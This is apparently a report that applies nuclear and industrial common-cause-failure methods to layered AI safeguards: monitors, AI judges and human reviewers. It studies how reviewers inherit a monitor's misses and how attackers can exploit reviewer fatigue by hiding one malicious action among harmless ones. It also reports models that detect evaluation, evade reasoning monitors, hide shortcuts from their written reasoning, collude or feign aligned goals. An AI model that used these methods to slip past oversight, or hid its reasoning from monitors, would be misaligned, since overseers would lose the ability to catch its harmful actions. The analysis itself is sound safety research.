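Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five into one formula. (Taewon Yang is not the Yang who tested agent checks.)

chance of a second error after a first = a + (1 − a)p

The degree of dependence, a, is 0% at the zero level, 5% at low, 14.3% at moderate, 50% at high and 100% at complete. When the two tasks have equal error rates, a equals φ, because dividing the joint miss rate formula for φ by p gives a conditional miss rate of p + φ(1 − p). The two Claude judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions had a φ of about 0.43, just below high dependence. Even low dependence equals the highest β for a logic subsystem in the IEC checklist.

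As with the beta factor, making only the second task more reliable helps little at the higher dependence levels. Under high dependence, cutting p from 1% to 0.1% reduces the chance of a second error only from 50.5% to 50.05%.

### Choosing a level

Most analysts need a quicker way to pick a level than a detailed study of each task. SPAR-H, a simplified method that Gertman and colleagues published in 2005, keeps THERP's five levels and selects one with four questions:

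- Does the same crew perform both actions?
- Are the actions close together in time?
- Do they take place in the same location?
- Do additional cues appear before the second action?

If the same crew acts twice in the same place within a short time, the table gives complete dependence. If the second action is in a different place, the level is high instead. A different crew gets moderate dependence if it acts soon afterwards and low dependence if it acts later, regardless of location and cues. Analysts can also decide that two actions have no connection and skip the calculation.

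*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) explains that the table is meant to identify situations in which a mistaken mindset is likely to persist. An operator who misunderstands what is happening will probably keep choosing the wrong actions until new information corrects the misunderstanding. The information has to be convincing, because it doesn't help if operators explain it away. A change of crew or a long delay may help, but neither guarantees independence, because a whole organisation can share a mistaken belief. By contrast, an operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button is no more likely to make another error as a result.

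Their example is a coolant leak at a pressurised-water reactor during a shutdown. A relief valve stuck open, and the coolant level dropped about 15 inches before operators isolated the leak. Regulators considered what would have happened if the operators had failed to diagnose it. As the level kept falling, the pumps would have begun to cavitate and alarms would have sounded. Whaley and Kelly conclude that the operators would have had to recognise the leak at that point, so they give the next action, injecting coolant, zero dependence on the failed diagnosis. If an AI monitor wrongly labels an action safe, the reviewer may receive no such alarm, or any other sign that something is wrong.

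The two methods also start from opposite assumptions. THERP deals with small steps such as turning switches, and it assumes dependence unless the analyst justifies leaving it out. Whaley and Kelly consider independence more likely between the larger events that SPAR-H covers, and *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H* argues that analysts should not expect to apply dependence often. THERP's assumption seems to suit AI review better, because the reviewer and the monitor judge the same item, often within moments of each other and from the same information.

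The NRC has since developed a more detailed method, IDHEAS-ECA. Analysts identify how a first failure changes the context of later actions, work out which tasks and performance factors the change affects, and recalculate the error probability from the new context. This method would suit AI review better than a fixed dependence level, but it needs a model of how reviewers make mistakes.

Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, point out that THERP's scale also cannot represent negative dependence. Like the beta factor, it stops at zero. A reviewer might do best where a monitor does worst, for example by checking database commands more carefully because they know the monitor is weak on them.

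### Little data behind the levels

Swain and Guttmann chose the intermediate levels to give believable answers. They had previously put low dependence about a quarter of the way from independence to certainty, but abandoned this because the jump from zero to low was too large. Yang and Park report that the final values had no documented technical basis and that engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years, even though Swain and Guttmann recommended revising them as data became available.

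Yang and Park tried to estimate the values from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. Professional operators made too few errors on the simplified simulator to be useful. For each pair of actions, the researchers counted how often students failed the first and how often they failed both. The degree of dependence is then

a = (m − wp) ÷ (w(1 − p))

where w is the number of trials with a failure on the first action and m is the number with failures on both. The eight pairs in their worked table gave values from 20% to 100%, all above moderate dependence. However, each value rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials.

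The estimates also depend on p, which Yang and Park set at 0.1%, SPAR-H's standard figure for an action. They could not measure p directly because earlier errors might already have influenced every action in the experiment. But students failed some actions far more often than 0.1% of the time. In one pair, 53% of those who failed the first action also failed the second, giving an a of 53%. Overall, students failed the second action about 33% of the time, and using that rate for p would reduce a to about 30%. Some of the apparent dependence may therefore be due to the difficulty of the actions themselves.

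Yang and Park also tested whether six features of a pair of actions predicted its dependence, and together the features explained about 36% of the variation. Dependence was lower when the two actions used different parts of the control interface, as a checklist designer would expect. But it was 28 percentage points higher when the actions involved different kinds of thinking, such as gathering information and then carrying out a step. Yang and Park suggest that such pairs may be stages of one continuous task. Giving a human reviewer a different kind of job from the monitor's might therefore earn checklist points without reducing dependence, although these results are preliminary.

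### A person reviewing an AI monitor's decisions

The protection a reviewer adds depends first on which items they see. Suppose an AI agent attempts 10,000 harmful actions, and the monitor flags 9,500 and misses 500. Suppose also that a reviewer working without the monitor would miss 10% of harmful actions.

If the reviewer sees only flagged actions, the 500 harmful actions that the monitor missed go ahead however careful or independent-minded the reviewer is. Dependence is complete because of the way the company has arranged the work. If the reviewer also wrongly approves 10% of the harmful actions that were flagged, another 950 get through, for a total of 1,450. Automatically blocking everything flagged would have let through only 500. The reviewer is still useful for releasing harmless actions that the monitor flagged by mistake, but is not a backup for the monitor's misses.

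To act as a backup, a reviewer must also see actions that the monitor passed. Under the SPAR-H table, a person would probably count as a different crew from the monitor. If they review each action soon after the monitor does, the dependence level is moderate. The reviewer then misses (1 + 0.6) ÷ 7, or about 23%, of the monitor's 500 misses, and 114 harmful actions get through.

However, none of the table's four questions covers whether the reviewer knows the monitor's verdict, so the table gives the same level either way. Whaley and Kelly let analysts choose another level with justification, and their account of mindset provides a reason to do so here.

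In the first case, the reviewer's screen shows the monitor's verdict of "safe" and a short summary written by the same model. High dependence is a reasonable choice because the reviewer starts with the monitor's interpretation and gets little information that could overturn it. The reviewer then misses (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or 55%, of the harmful actions the monitor missed, so 275 get through. If the summary leaves out the harmful step and the reviewer reads nothing else, dependence for that action is effectively complete.

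In the second case, the reviewer reads the original action and records a decision before seeing any verdict. The monitor cannot influence that decision, but some actions may be hard for both to recognise, so low dependence is a safer assumption than zero. The reviewer misses (1 + 1.9) ÷ 20, or 14.5%, so about 73 harmful actions get through, compared with 50 under zero dependence.

The same person and monitor therefore let through almost four times as many harmful actions in the first case as in the second. The examples identify a design choice worth testing, but they cannot show how much it matters because this ratio depends entirely on the assumed dependence levels.

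Showing a good reviewer the monitor's verdict could even let more harmful actions through than using the reviewer alone. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and the reviewer alone would miss only 5%. Under high dependence, the reviewer misses 52.5% of what the monitor missed, so 10.5% of all harmful actions get through, more than twice the reviewer's own miss rate. A developer could not detect this by testing the monitor and the reviewer separately, because the verdict changes how the reviewer behaves. The developer would have to test the reviewer with the verdict on the screen.

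Independent review also takes time, so companies may apply it only to a sample. If the reviewer in the second case checks a random tenth of the actions that the monitor passed, about 50 of the 500 misses will be among them. The reviewer will catch about 43, leaving 457. Sampling may still be useful for measuring the monitor's miss rate, but it provides little direct protection.

### Fatigue and habitual approval

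Even a reviewer who sees every action may stop examining each one properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users of AI agents repeatedly approve requests just to keep the agent working, until they no longer pay close attention. These users must also follow a large and varied stream of information while doing their own work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that people may come to trust automated outputs too much, disengage, and eventually lose the skills to review them. These weaknesses can go unnoticed for a long time before contributing to a visible failure.

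Companies that build agents have reported similar concerns. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability of asking people to confirm each action. Microsoft argued for sending reviewers only high-impact or uncertain actions. The document also cites Google DeepMind work on attackers who might deliberately tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

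*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how fatigue affects a reviewer of AI agents' actions. A language model rated the risk of 125 actions, chosen to include many hard cases, and the system referred those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfect up to a set number of reviews. After that, its reliability fell by 2 percentage points per review until it reached 20%.

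| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring every action to reviewers was less safe in every case because routine reviews used up the attention needed for dangerous actions. As Turan acknowledges, this follows directly from the assumption that reviewers get worse with each extra review. The result cannot show whether real reviewers tire at this rate or where the safest setting would be. The high miss rates are also due to a weak automated check and a deliberately difficult set of actions.

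An attacker could exploit the same weakness by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews. When the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it referred 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions, but with 250 its success rate reached about 80%, the same maximum as with the higher referral rate.

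In such a system, the monitor's false alarms affect the reviewer's miss rate, a coupling factor that the four SPAR-H questions do not cover. This also complicates the case for adding layers, because each extra layer can send more harmless actions to the same person. An analyst could include fatigue in the reviewer's basic error rate (p) or in the dependence level, but Whaley and Kelly warn against counting the same influence in both.

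Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan asked a language model to label the 125 actions while playing each of three personas. The cautious persona called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the personas were not human reviewers, this figure is weak evidence of how much people would disagree. Turan proposes an experiment with people to measure a fatigue curve for reviewing agents' actions, which Turan believes would be the first.

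### Whether a referral counts as a catch

Some automated safeguards are hard to score because they refer some actions to human reviewers, and data on reviewers are lacking. Of the 560 dangerous actions in Yang's study, GPT-5.5 referred 47 to a person, Haiku 17, Sonnet 12, Opus 2 and the rule filter 3. Five conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted these referrals as catches or misses.

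| Result | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which a rule-and-judge pair significantly beat a pair of judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 caught after all three Anthropic judges missed them | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers in pairs of GPT-5.5 and another judge | 1.40, 1.40 and 1.57 | 1.34, 1.34 and 1.44 |

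Counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look like the most accurate judge instead of an ordinary one, and made its errors appear less connected with those of the other judges. Yang attributes this to how often GPT-5.5 used the referral option and warns against reading it as a difference in security between vendors.

The two scores correspond to a reviewer who catches every dangerous referral and one who catches none. A real reviewer would probably fall between them. If the reviewer wrongly approves a fraction r of these referrals, then

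dangerous actions let through = 8 + 47r

A reviewer who approves 10% of the dangerous actions that the judge refers would let through about 13 of the 560 dangerous actions in total, or 2.3%. At 80%, the error rate of Turan's fully fatigued reviewer, about 46 would get through, or 8.1%. Yang recommends reporting both scores when a judge often refers actions. A developer with a human reviewer could replace the two extremes with a measured value of r if the test reproduces the reviewer's normal workload and gives the reviewer the same information from the AI judge. That value would apply only to referrals, not to actions the judge had labelled safe, because a referral warns the reviewer that something may be wrong.

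## Which checklist categories carry over to AI safeguards

An engineering category is useful for AI safeguards if it has an AI counterpart that affects how often two safeguards miss the same cases. Most IEC categories have a counterpart, but there is evidence about the counterpart's effect for only a few. The table covers the eight IEC categories, the separate credit for diagnostic tests, and a group of questions about physical stress.

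| Category | Engineering purpose | Nearest AI counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Keep one fire, leak or cut cable from reaching every channel | Separate inputs and sources of evidence | Carries over |
| Diversity and redundancy | Keep one weakness from disabling every channel | Different mechanisms, such as fixed rules and a language model | Carries over for mechanism, barely for vendor |
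| Complexity, design and maturity | Favour simple equipment with a long record | Simple checks and long-used models | Carries over in part |
| Assessment and feedback | Find shared causes and design them out | Review of cases that several layers missed | Carries over |
| Procedures and human interface | Keep staff from repeating one mistake on every channel | Staggered updates and separately chosen thresholds | Carries over |
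| Competence, training and safety culture | Make staff alert to shared failures | The same training for developers and reviewers | Carries over in part |
| Environmental control | Keep equipment within the conditions it was built for | Limits on access and inputs | Carries over in part |
| Environmental testing | Show that equipment withstands stress | Tests by an adaptive attacker | Carries over in part |
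| Diagnostic tests | Find the first failure before the second | Checks that reveal a miss in time to act | Carries over in part |
| Questions on temperature, vibration and component ratings | Protect hardware from physical stress | None | No counterpart |

### Separate inputs and different mechanisms

IEC awards separation points for running the channels' signal cables apart and for putting the channels on different circuit boards or in different cabinets. An AI developer could likewise run two classifiers in different data centres, but this would help only with outages. Two copies of one classifier will normally give the same answer to the same prompt wherever they run.

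A shared input is the closer counterpart of a shared cable. INL made this change in its software checklist, where Shorthill and colleagues give the worst grade to any group of components with a single input source, however diverse the inputs are. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) supports the idea with evidence from AI systems, finding that wrongful payment approvals stayed among monitors that read the same evidence source.

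Separate evidence matters most when some of the evidence is false. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a database, and an attacker has altered a record to make it look like an unused test copy. A rule filter and an AI judge that both rely on the record will allow the deletion, even though they work differently. A check of recent activity in the database itself could still catch the mistake.

Safeguards that share evidence may do little harm by sharing it when the evidence is accurate. Yang's rule filter and AI judges read the same text for each action, and Yang detected no dependence between them. Before deciding how many points to give for separation, an assessor therefore needs to know whether an attacker can tamper with the input.

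For diversity, the IEC checklist already gives slightly more points for a different mechanism than for a different supplier. Two sensors that use different physical principles, such as pressure and temperature, earn 7.5 points. Sensors with different electrical designs earn 5.5, and using a different manufacturer is one way to qualify. IEC adds that the second product must not be the first one rebranded. This condition would be useful for AI, where two companies may sell safeguards built on the same model.

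The gap between those two scores looks too small for AI judges, because changing the vendor reduced overlap far less than changing the mechanism did in Yang's study. But under Alotaibi and Ahmed's adaptive attack, a different mechanism sometimes added nothing. A different mechanism should earn points only if the layer also catches a useful share of the attacks it is likely to face.

IEC also gives credit for extra channels. A logic subsystem with three channels, any one of which can trigger a shutdown, earns 1.5 points, and one with four earns 2.5. Three AI judges that can each block an action would earn 1.5 points. But a third judge added little protection in Yang's data, so extra judges of the same kind should earn very little credit.

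Credit for separate design teams is also doubtful. IEC gives two points if different designers worked on each channel without communicating. Competing companies meet this condition almost automatically, but their models can still make the same mistakes, as the coding agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment did.

### Maturity without a stable product

Four of the ten points for complexity, design and maturity depend on experience. A logic subsystem scores 2.5 if the same hardware has run in similar environments for more than five years, and another 1.5 if its design uses techniques that have been used successfully for that long. The leading AI models cannot get the 2.5 points, because companies replace them within months.

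A long record is valuable in engineering because users find faults and designers remove them. An AI update may remove old weaknesses but also add new ones. In Yang's study, the newer version of Sonnet missed far more dangerous actions than the older one, so experience with the older version would have been a poor guide to the newer one.

When the models changed, the overlap between Yang's layers changed less than their separate miss rates. A developer might therefore give some credit to a type of pair with a long record, such as a rule filter with a language model, even if the model is new. Yang's comparison covered only two replaced models, too few to determine how many points to give.

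The simplicity category carries over more easily to pattern filters than to language models. IEC gives one point to a system with no more than about ten inputs or outputs per channel. A person can inspect a filter with 174 fixed patterns rule by rule, but a language model accepts any text, and nobody can list the conditions in which it will fail.

The category also includes conservative ratings, which means that engineers run a component well below the stress it can withstand. For example, a part built for 200 volts may run at 100. A stricter classifier threshold is only a loose counterpart, because it also blocks more harmless prompts and may still pass a harmful prompt that the classifier confidently labels harmless. Protection against excess voltage has no direct counterpart either.

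### Analysis, maintenance and staff

The IEC checklist's questions on assessment and feedback apply to AI safeguards almost word for word. Govardhan Rao and colleagues list three: whether engineers have used failure analysis to find and remove common causes, whether design reviews cover such causes, and whether staff fully analyse field failures and feed the results into the design. An AI developer can do all three with records of harmful cases that got past its safeguards.

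The beta factor depends on which misses the developer analyses. Yang's cloud rules improved the filter but did not reduce joint misses, because they blocked only actions that the judges had already caught. A developer who had fed back only the actions that both layers missed would have worked on a much shorter list. A checklist could therefore include a question on whether staff review joint misses separately.

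Feedback can also make layers more alike. If a developer trains every classifier on the same incident reports, all of them should improve on those incidents, but they may also learn the same mistaken pattern. IEC awards points for feedback on the assumption that it reduces common-cause failures. For safeguards that learn from data, the developer would need to test the whole stack after each round of training to confirm that benefit.

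Among the questions on procedures, staggered maintenance has a clear counterpart in AI safeguards. Engineers earn these points by finishing work on one channel and letting its diagnostic tests run successfully before they start on the next. An AI developer could likewise update one safeguard at a time and measure joint misses between updates. The developer would need to control when models change. Yang lacked that control when a supplier substituted an older model.

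Another question in the engineering list is whether maintenance documents forbid staff from moving parts, such as cables, that are meant to stay independent. An AI company would make the equivalent mistake if it moved two safeguards onto the same hosted model to save money. A design document might still describe them as different long afterward.

One operating decision can also weaken several layers, as the lenient thresholds in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment may have done. A company that applies the same false-alarm target to every filter creates a common cause of failure that comparing the filters' designs would not reveal.

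Decisions of this kind may deserve more weight than the 10 points IEC gives to procedures. Govardhan Rao traced most common-cause failures in railway records to operations, which also suggests giving them more weight. In the IEC checklist, people maintain the channels, but in an AI stack a human reviewer is also a channel, so an assessor needs to score the reviewer's dependence on the monitor separately.

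Training and safety culture are harder to judge because none of the AI studies measured whether teaching developers about shared failures reduces joint misses. Such training seems sensible, and IEC gives 5 points for training maintainers in this way.

Dung and Mai offer a reason to keep culture on the list. They use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, often some performance, and argue that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to go without the protection. A company under competitive pressure could therefore loosen several safeguards at once. An assessor would learn more from asking who can approve such a change than from judging the company's general attitude to safety.

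### Detecting a miss in time

The IEC method gives credit for diagnostic tests because the second channel often fails some time after the first. AI layers that check the same prompt have no such delay, because a prompt that falls in a blind spot they share gets past all of them almost immediately.

Tests can still help with later cases. An attacker who finds a working prompt may use it many times, so the relevant period runs from the first miss until the developer fixes the weakness. Suppose a reviewer examines a random 1% of the prompts that got through and always recognises a harmful one. After an attacker has used the same prompt 100 times, there is a 37% chance that the reviewer has seen none of those uses. Sampling more prompts would shorten this period, as would automatically blocking similar prompts after the first discovery.

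Misses by AI safeguards are also harder to detect than many hardware faults. A broken sensor may give an impossible reading or none at all, while a classifier that misses a harmful prompt returns an ordinary "harmless" label. Comparing two layers reveals the cases that only one of them missed, but not the cases that both missed, because both layers give the same wrong result.

IEC faced a related problem, because checks between channels work only if the system's state keeps changing or engineers can briefly change it without disturbing the process. An AI developer could similarly plant harmful test cases in live traffic and stop them before they cause damage, but the results would cover only the kinds of harm the developer had thought to include.

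IEC also assumes that diagnostic tests are as dependable as the safety function requires. An AI judge that audits two classifiers would not meet this condition if all three missed the same attacks. Diagnostic credit therefore carries over only for checks that use information the layers lack, such as a user's report of harm, and that lead to action before the attacker has much time to repeat the attack.

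### Test conditions and real use

The IEC checklist has three questions on environmental control. The one about limiting access carries over directly, since a person who can edit one safeguard's settings may be able to edit the others' too. Another is whether the equipment will always operate within the temperatures, humidity, vibration and other conditions in which engineers tested it. These conditions can shut down a classifier's server, but they don't make the classifier misjudge a prompt.

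A looser counterpart is to restrict inputs to the languages, lengths and tasks that the developer has tested. This could be useful, since Yang's rule filter missed far more of the actions that its default rules did not target. Its misses on those actions still had little overlap with the judges' misses, so leaving the tested range can greatly increase misses without increasing the share common to both layers.

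Environmental testing is riskier to copy because a single answer earns many points. An AI version of the checklist might give those points to any stack of safeguards that passed a standard set of harmful prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed's likelihood filter could have done well on such a test, yet it was useless against prompts tailored to it. Points should depend on tests by an attacker who can adapt to the safeguards.

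Engineers also rely on type tests, which Govardhan Rao and colleagues describe as qualifying a component by testing one or more similar ones. Valves of the same make are likely to respond similarly to heat, but two versions of an AI model with the same name may differ widely in what they miss. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests after every update.

AI models, unlike pressure sensors, may also detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

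An agent that recognises a test might avoid harmful actions that it would take in ordinary use. The tester would then see few misses from any layer and could not estimate how often misses occur together. This problem mainly affects tests in which the agent chooses its own actions. Yang avoided part of the problem by giving the judges a prepared list of dangerous actions, although an AI judge, unlike a fixed rule filter, might still recognise that list as a test.

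Testing still has value, but these difficulties are a reason to award few points for passing a test by itself and more for tests that resemble normal use and produce enough failures to compare the layers.

### Coupling factors missing from the engineering lists

Hardware does not learn from examples, so the IEC checklist has no questions about what a component learned or from whom. A checklist for AI safeguards would need new questions for at least five coupling factors.

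**A shared base model.** Companies often adapt one large general model, called a base model, for several purposes, so a refusal-trained assistant, a guard classifier and an AI judge might all inherit the same weaknesses. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Alotaibi and Ahmed could not clearly separate it from shared difficulty even for two probes that read the same network. The checklist should record the base model of every layer, but the evidence does not yet support a large fixed penalty for sharing one.

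**Shared training data and labels.** Two classifiers trained on the same examples may share gaps, and they may also share errors if one group of people or one AI model labelled all the examples. For instance, a labeller who does not recognise a drug's street name may mark requests about it as harmless, and both classifiers may then let such requests through. Buying the second classifier from another vendor would not help if that vendor had used the same labelled examples.

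**A shared definition of harm.** Several layers may apply the same policy correctly and all miss a harm that it leaves out. Govardhan Rao and colleagues' extended checklist includes a related question about whether different teams developed redundant systems from separate requirements. But if AI safeguards use separate definitions, a layer whose definition is broader than the company intended will block material that the company meant to allow.

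Tests can also fail to reveal a gap in the definition. If the testers use the same policy to label their cases, they will label the omitted harm as harmless, so allowing it will not count as a miss for any layer. The measured beta factor could be close to zero even though every layer allowed the same kind of harm. To detect the gap, someone outside the team that wrote the policy would have to label at least some of the test cases.

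**Transferable attacks.** An attack is transferable if a prompt written to defeat one safeguard also works against another. Transfer depends on the attacker's method as well as on the two safeguards, so an assessor cannot judge it from design documents. The checklist would need results from a test in which attackers write prompts to defeat one safeguard and then try them on the others.

**Training that alters what a monitor reads.** Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop did not mean that it took fewer.

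A monitor that can recognise a shortcut only when the model mentions it would have missed at least 11.2% of shortcuts before the penalty and at least 36.4% afterwards, with no change to the monitor itself. Training and monitoring are both supposed to protect against the same behaviour, but here a fault in training removed the evidence that the monitor needed.

The accident also shows a limit of scoring a design on paper. An assessor could ask whether the developer penalises anything in the text that a monitor reads. Based on Google's intended design, the answer would have been no, and Google cites the episode as an example of why it avoids such penalties. An accurate answer would have required checking the training run.

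### Failure modes shared by alignment methods

Dung and Mai's comparison of seven ways to make a model behave safely suggests further questions, because it starts from the conditions in which methods fail. Most of the seven are training methods, so the comparison is more relevant to refusal training than to separate monitors or human review.

In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. Training from AI feedback replaces some or all of those ratings with another model's. Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that are linked to ideas such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without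 pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and the developer trains a stronger system on the results.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven that could affect many methods:

- developers are unwilling or unable to bear the method's cost;
- AI capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps;
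- models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general;
- judging work is not much easier than doing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

"Yes" in the table means that the method is vulnerable. The columns follow the order of the list.

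| Method | Cost | Capability | Pretence | Collusion | Narrow training | Judging | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
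| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Training from human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. People cannot reliably rate work far beyond their own abilities, and a model that pretends to behave well may earn good ratings without changing its aims. Models trained this way can still become misaligned after narrow training on insecure code. Dung and Mai exclude the cost condition because companies already use the method and profit from it, and the collusion condition because the ratings come directly from people.

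All five weaknesses also affect AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these three methods carries a high risk, because adding the second or third does not remove any condition in which the first may fail. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from the same model.

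Debate and representation engineering share only one "yes", in the column for new situations. Dung and Mai therefore consider the pair promising for research, if developers can make the two work together. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the listed conditions, but they are expensive, and companies may refuse to pay for them.

The table is a set of judgements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Their text is also inconsistent with the table in places. They name extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, where the table has "unclear", and they suggest that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. At one point they describe pretence as the only weakness of representation engineering, although the table also marks new situations as one.

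An assessor also cannot convert the overlaps into beta factors. Human feedback shares all five of its failure modes with AI feedback, but this does not mean that β is 100%. Some failure modes may arise more often than others, and two methods that share one may still fail on different cases.

The comparison is more useful for raising questions about assumptions. For example, an AI judge and a human reviewer both rely on being able to recognise a harmful action. If an agent's work becomes too complicated for either to judge, both may approve the same harmful action, even though they have different mechanisms and separate inputs. A question about collusion would also have to be added, because the checklists were written for hardware such as valves, which cannot cooperate to defeat the system they belong to.

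### A trial scoring

INL's original software table lets us try the existing categories on AI safeguards. The first pair below is two similar AI judges that read the same action, and the second is a rule filter and an AI judge. The grades are illustrative, and only the diversity grade differs between the pairs. INL's grades run from A (worst) to E (best).

| Sub-factor | Two judges: grade | Points | Filter and judge: grade | Points |
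|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | A | 23,976 | D | 135 |
| Separation (input similarity) | A | 23,976 | A | 23,976 |
| Understanding | A | 7,992 | A | 7,992 |
| Analysis | B | 1,422 | B | 1,422 |
| Man-machine interface | C | 379 | C | 379 |
| Safety culture | C | 221 | C | 221 |
| Control | C | 158 | C | 158 |
| Tests | B | 2,132 | B | 2,132 |
| **Total** | | **60,256** | | **36,415** |
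| **β (total ÷ 100,000)** | | **0.60** | | **0.36** |

The values derived from Yang's data were about 0.46 for Haiku and Opus and zero for the rule filter and Opus. The table ranks the two pairs correctly, but this is a weak test because improving one grade can only lower the total. The table's estimate for Haiku and Opus is within the range consistent with Yang's data, 0.28 to 0.69. Its estimate for the rule filter and Opus is three times the upper limit for that pair, 0.12.

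An error of this size would matter to a developer choosing a second layer. At Yang's measured miss rates, a β of 0.60 predicts that the two judges would both miss about 37 of the 560 dangerous actions, and a β of 0.36 predicts about 27 for the filter and judge. The actual numbers were 29 and 7. The developer would expect the filter to prevent about 9 more joint misses than a second judge, but it prevented 22 more.

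Govardhan Rao notes that conservatively high β estimates from the IEC method can lead engineers to add unnecessary safety features, which increase cost and complexity. In an AI stack, an unnecessary layer would also add false alarms.

The reasonable result for the two judges depends on which grades the assessor chooses. Haiku and Opus are different models, so an assessor could justify an A+ for diversity instead of an A. The total would then fall to 46,392 and β to 0.46, which matches the derived value. This match would prove nothing if the assessor had already seen Yang's results. Giving tests a worse grade, A instead of B, would raise the original estimate to 0.70.

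No choice of grades can correct the estimate for the filter and judge while they read the same input. The A for separation adds 0.24 even if every other row earns an E. Because the table adds its rows, a better diversity grade removes only the diversity points. The points for a shared input stay the same, even if the two layers have such different weaknesses that sharing it matters little.

This conflicts with Shorthill and colleagues' explanation of software failures, in which a common-cause failure needs both a shared defect and a shared event that triggers it. If a rule filter and a judge share no defect, sending them the same action cannot trigger a common-cause failure. In the sum, however, the absence of a shared defect and the presence of a shared trigger contribute to β separately.

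The same feature gives different designs the same β. If the two similar judges had separate input sources, their separation grade under Shorthill and colleagues' guide would rise from A to D, unless the inputs were fully diverse. Their β would then be 0.36, the same as for a rule filter and a judge that share an input. Separate inputs might protect the judges against a forged record but not help them catch a type of harm that neither recognises.

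Multiplying the two rows would represent the need for both a shared defect and a shared trigger. Dividing each row's points by its maximum and multiplying the results gives the filter and judge 0.0056 × 1, or a β of about 0.006, which fits Yang's result. But it gives the two judges 1 × 1, more than twice the derived value. The product would also be too optimistic on the public collection of risky code, where the filter and judges overlapped substantially. Shorthill and colleagues rejected a multiplied score for hardware because one strong defence could hide many weak ones, and a developer who gave a rule filter full credit for being different would run the same risk. INL's method also assumes similar components, so it wasn't designed for a filter and a judge.

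## What it would take to calibrate an AI checklist

Calibrating a checklist means adjusting its weights until its estimates match observed joint failures. None of the checklists covered so far has been calibrated. Researchers at SINTEF have done part of this work for oil and gas equipment, and their study is a useful guide to the data an AI checklist would need.

### Beta factors from 12,000 maintenance records

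Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. Earlier beta factors for this kind of safety equipment came mainly from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. The researchers spent three to five days at each installation, working out with its engineers what each notification meant. They sorted the faults into safe failures, dangerous failures that raised an automatic alarm, and dangerous failures that stayed hidden until a test or a real emergency. They used only the hidden failures to estimate β.

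The reviewers recorded a common-cause failure when components of the same type failed from the same root cause and the failures were found together, usually during the same test. The components did not have to be backups for each other, so two valves on neighbouring sections of a plant counted if they failed this way.

They kept a separate list of potential common-cause failures, in which one component failed for a reason that could have affected others. For example, one valve failed because staff had not lubricated it enough, and the same people maintained similar valves using the same procedure. These cases did not count towards β, but they influenced the weights in the checklists. The sites had not recognised or registered many of the actual shared failures as common-cause failures.

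Shutdown valves supplied the most data. The reviewers found 279 hidden dangerous failures among 1,120 valves. Of these failures, 211 were isolated and 68 belonged to 12 shared events. The obvious estimate of β is 68 ÷ 279, or 24%, but the study suggests 12%.

The obvious estimate is too high because β for a pair of valves measures only how often one valve fails when its partner does. Suppose an event disables 3 valves in a group of 20. All three count as shared failures, but if each one's partner is chosen at random from the other 19, the chance that the partner also failed is only about 11%.

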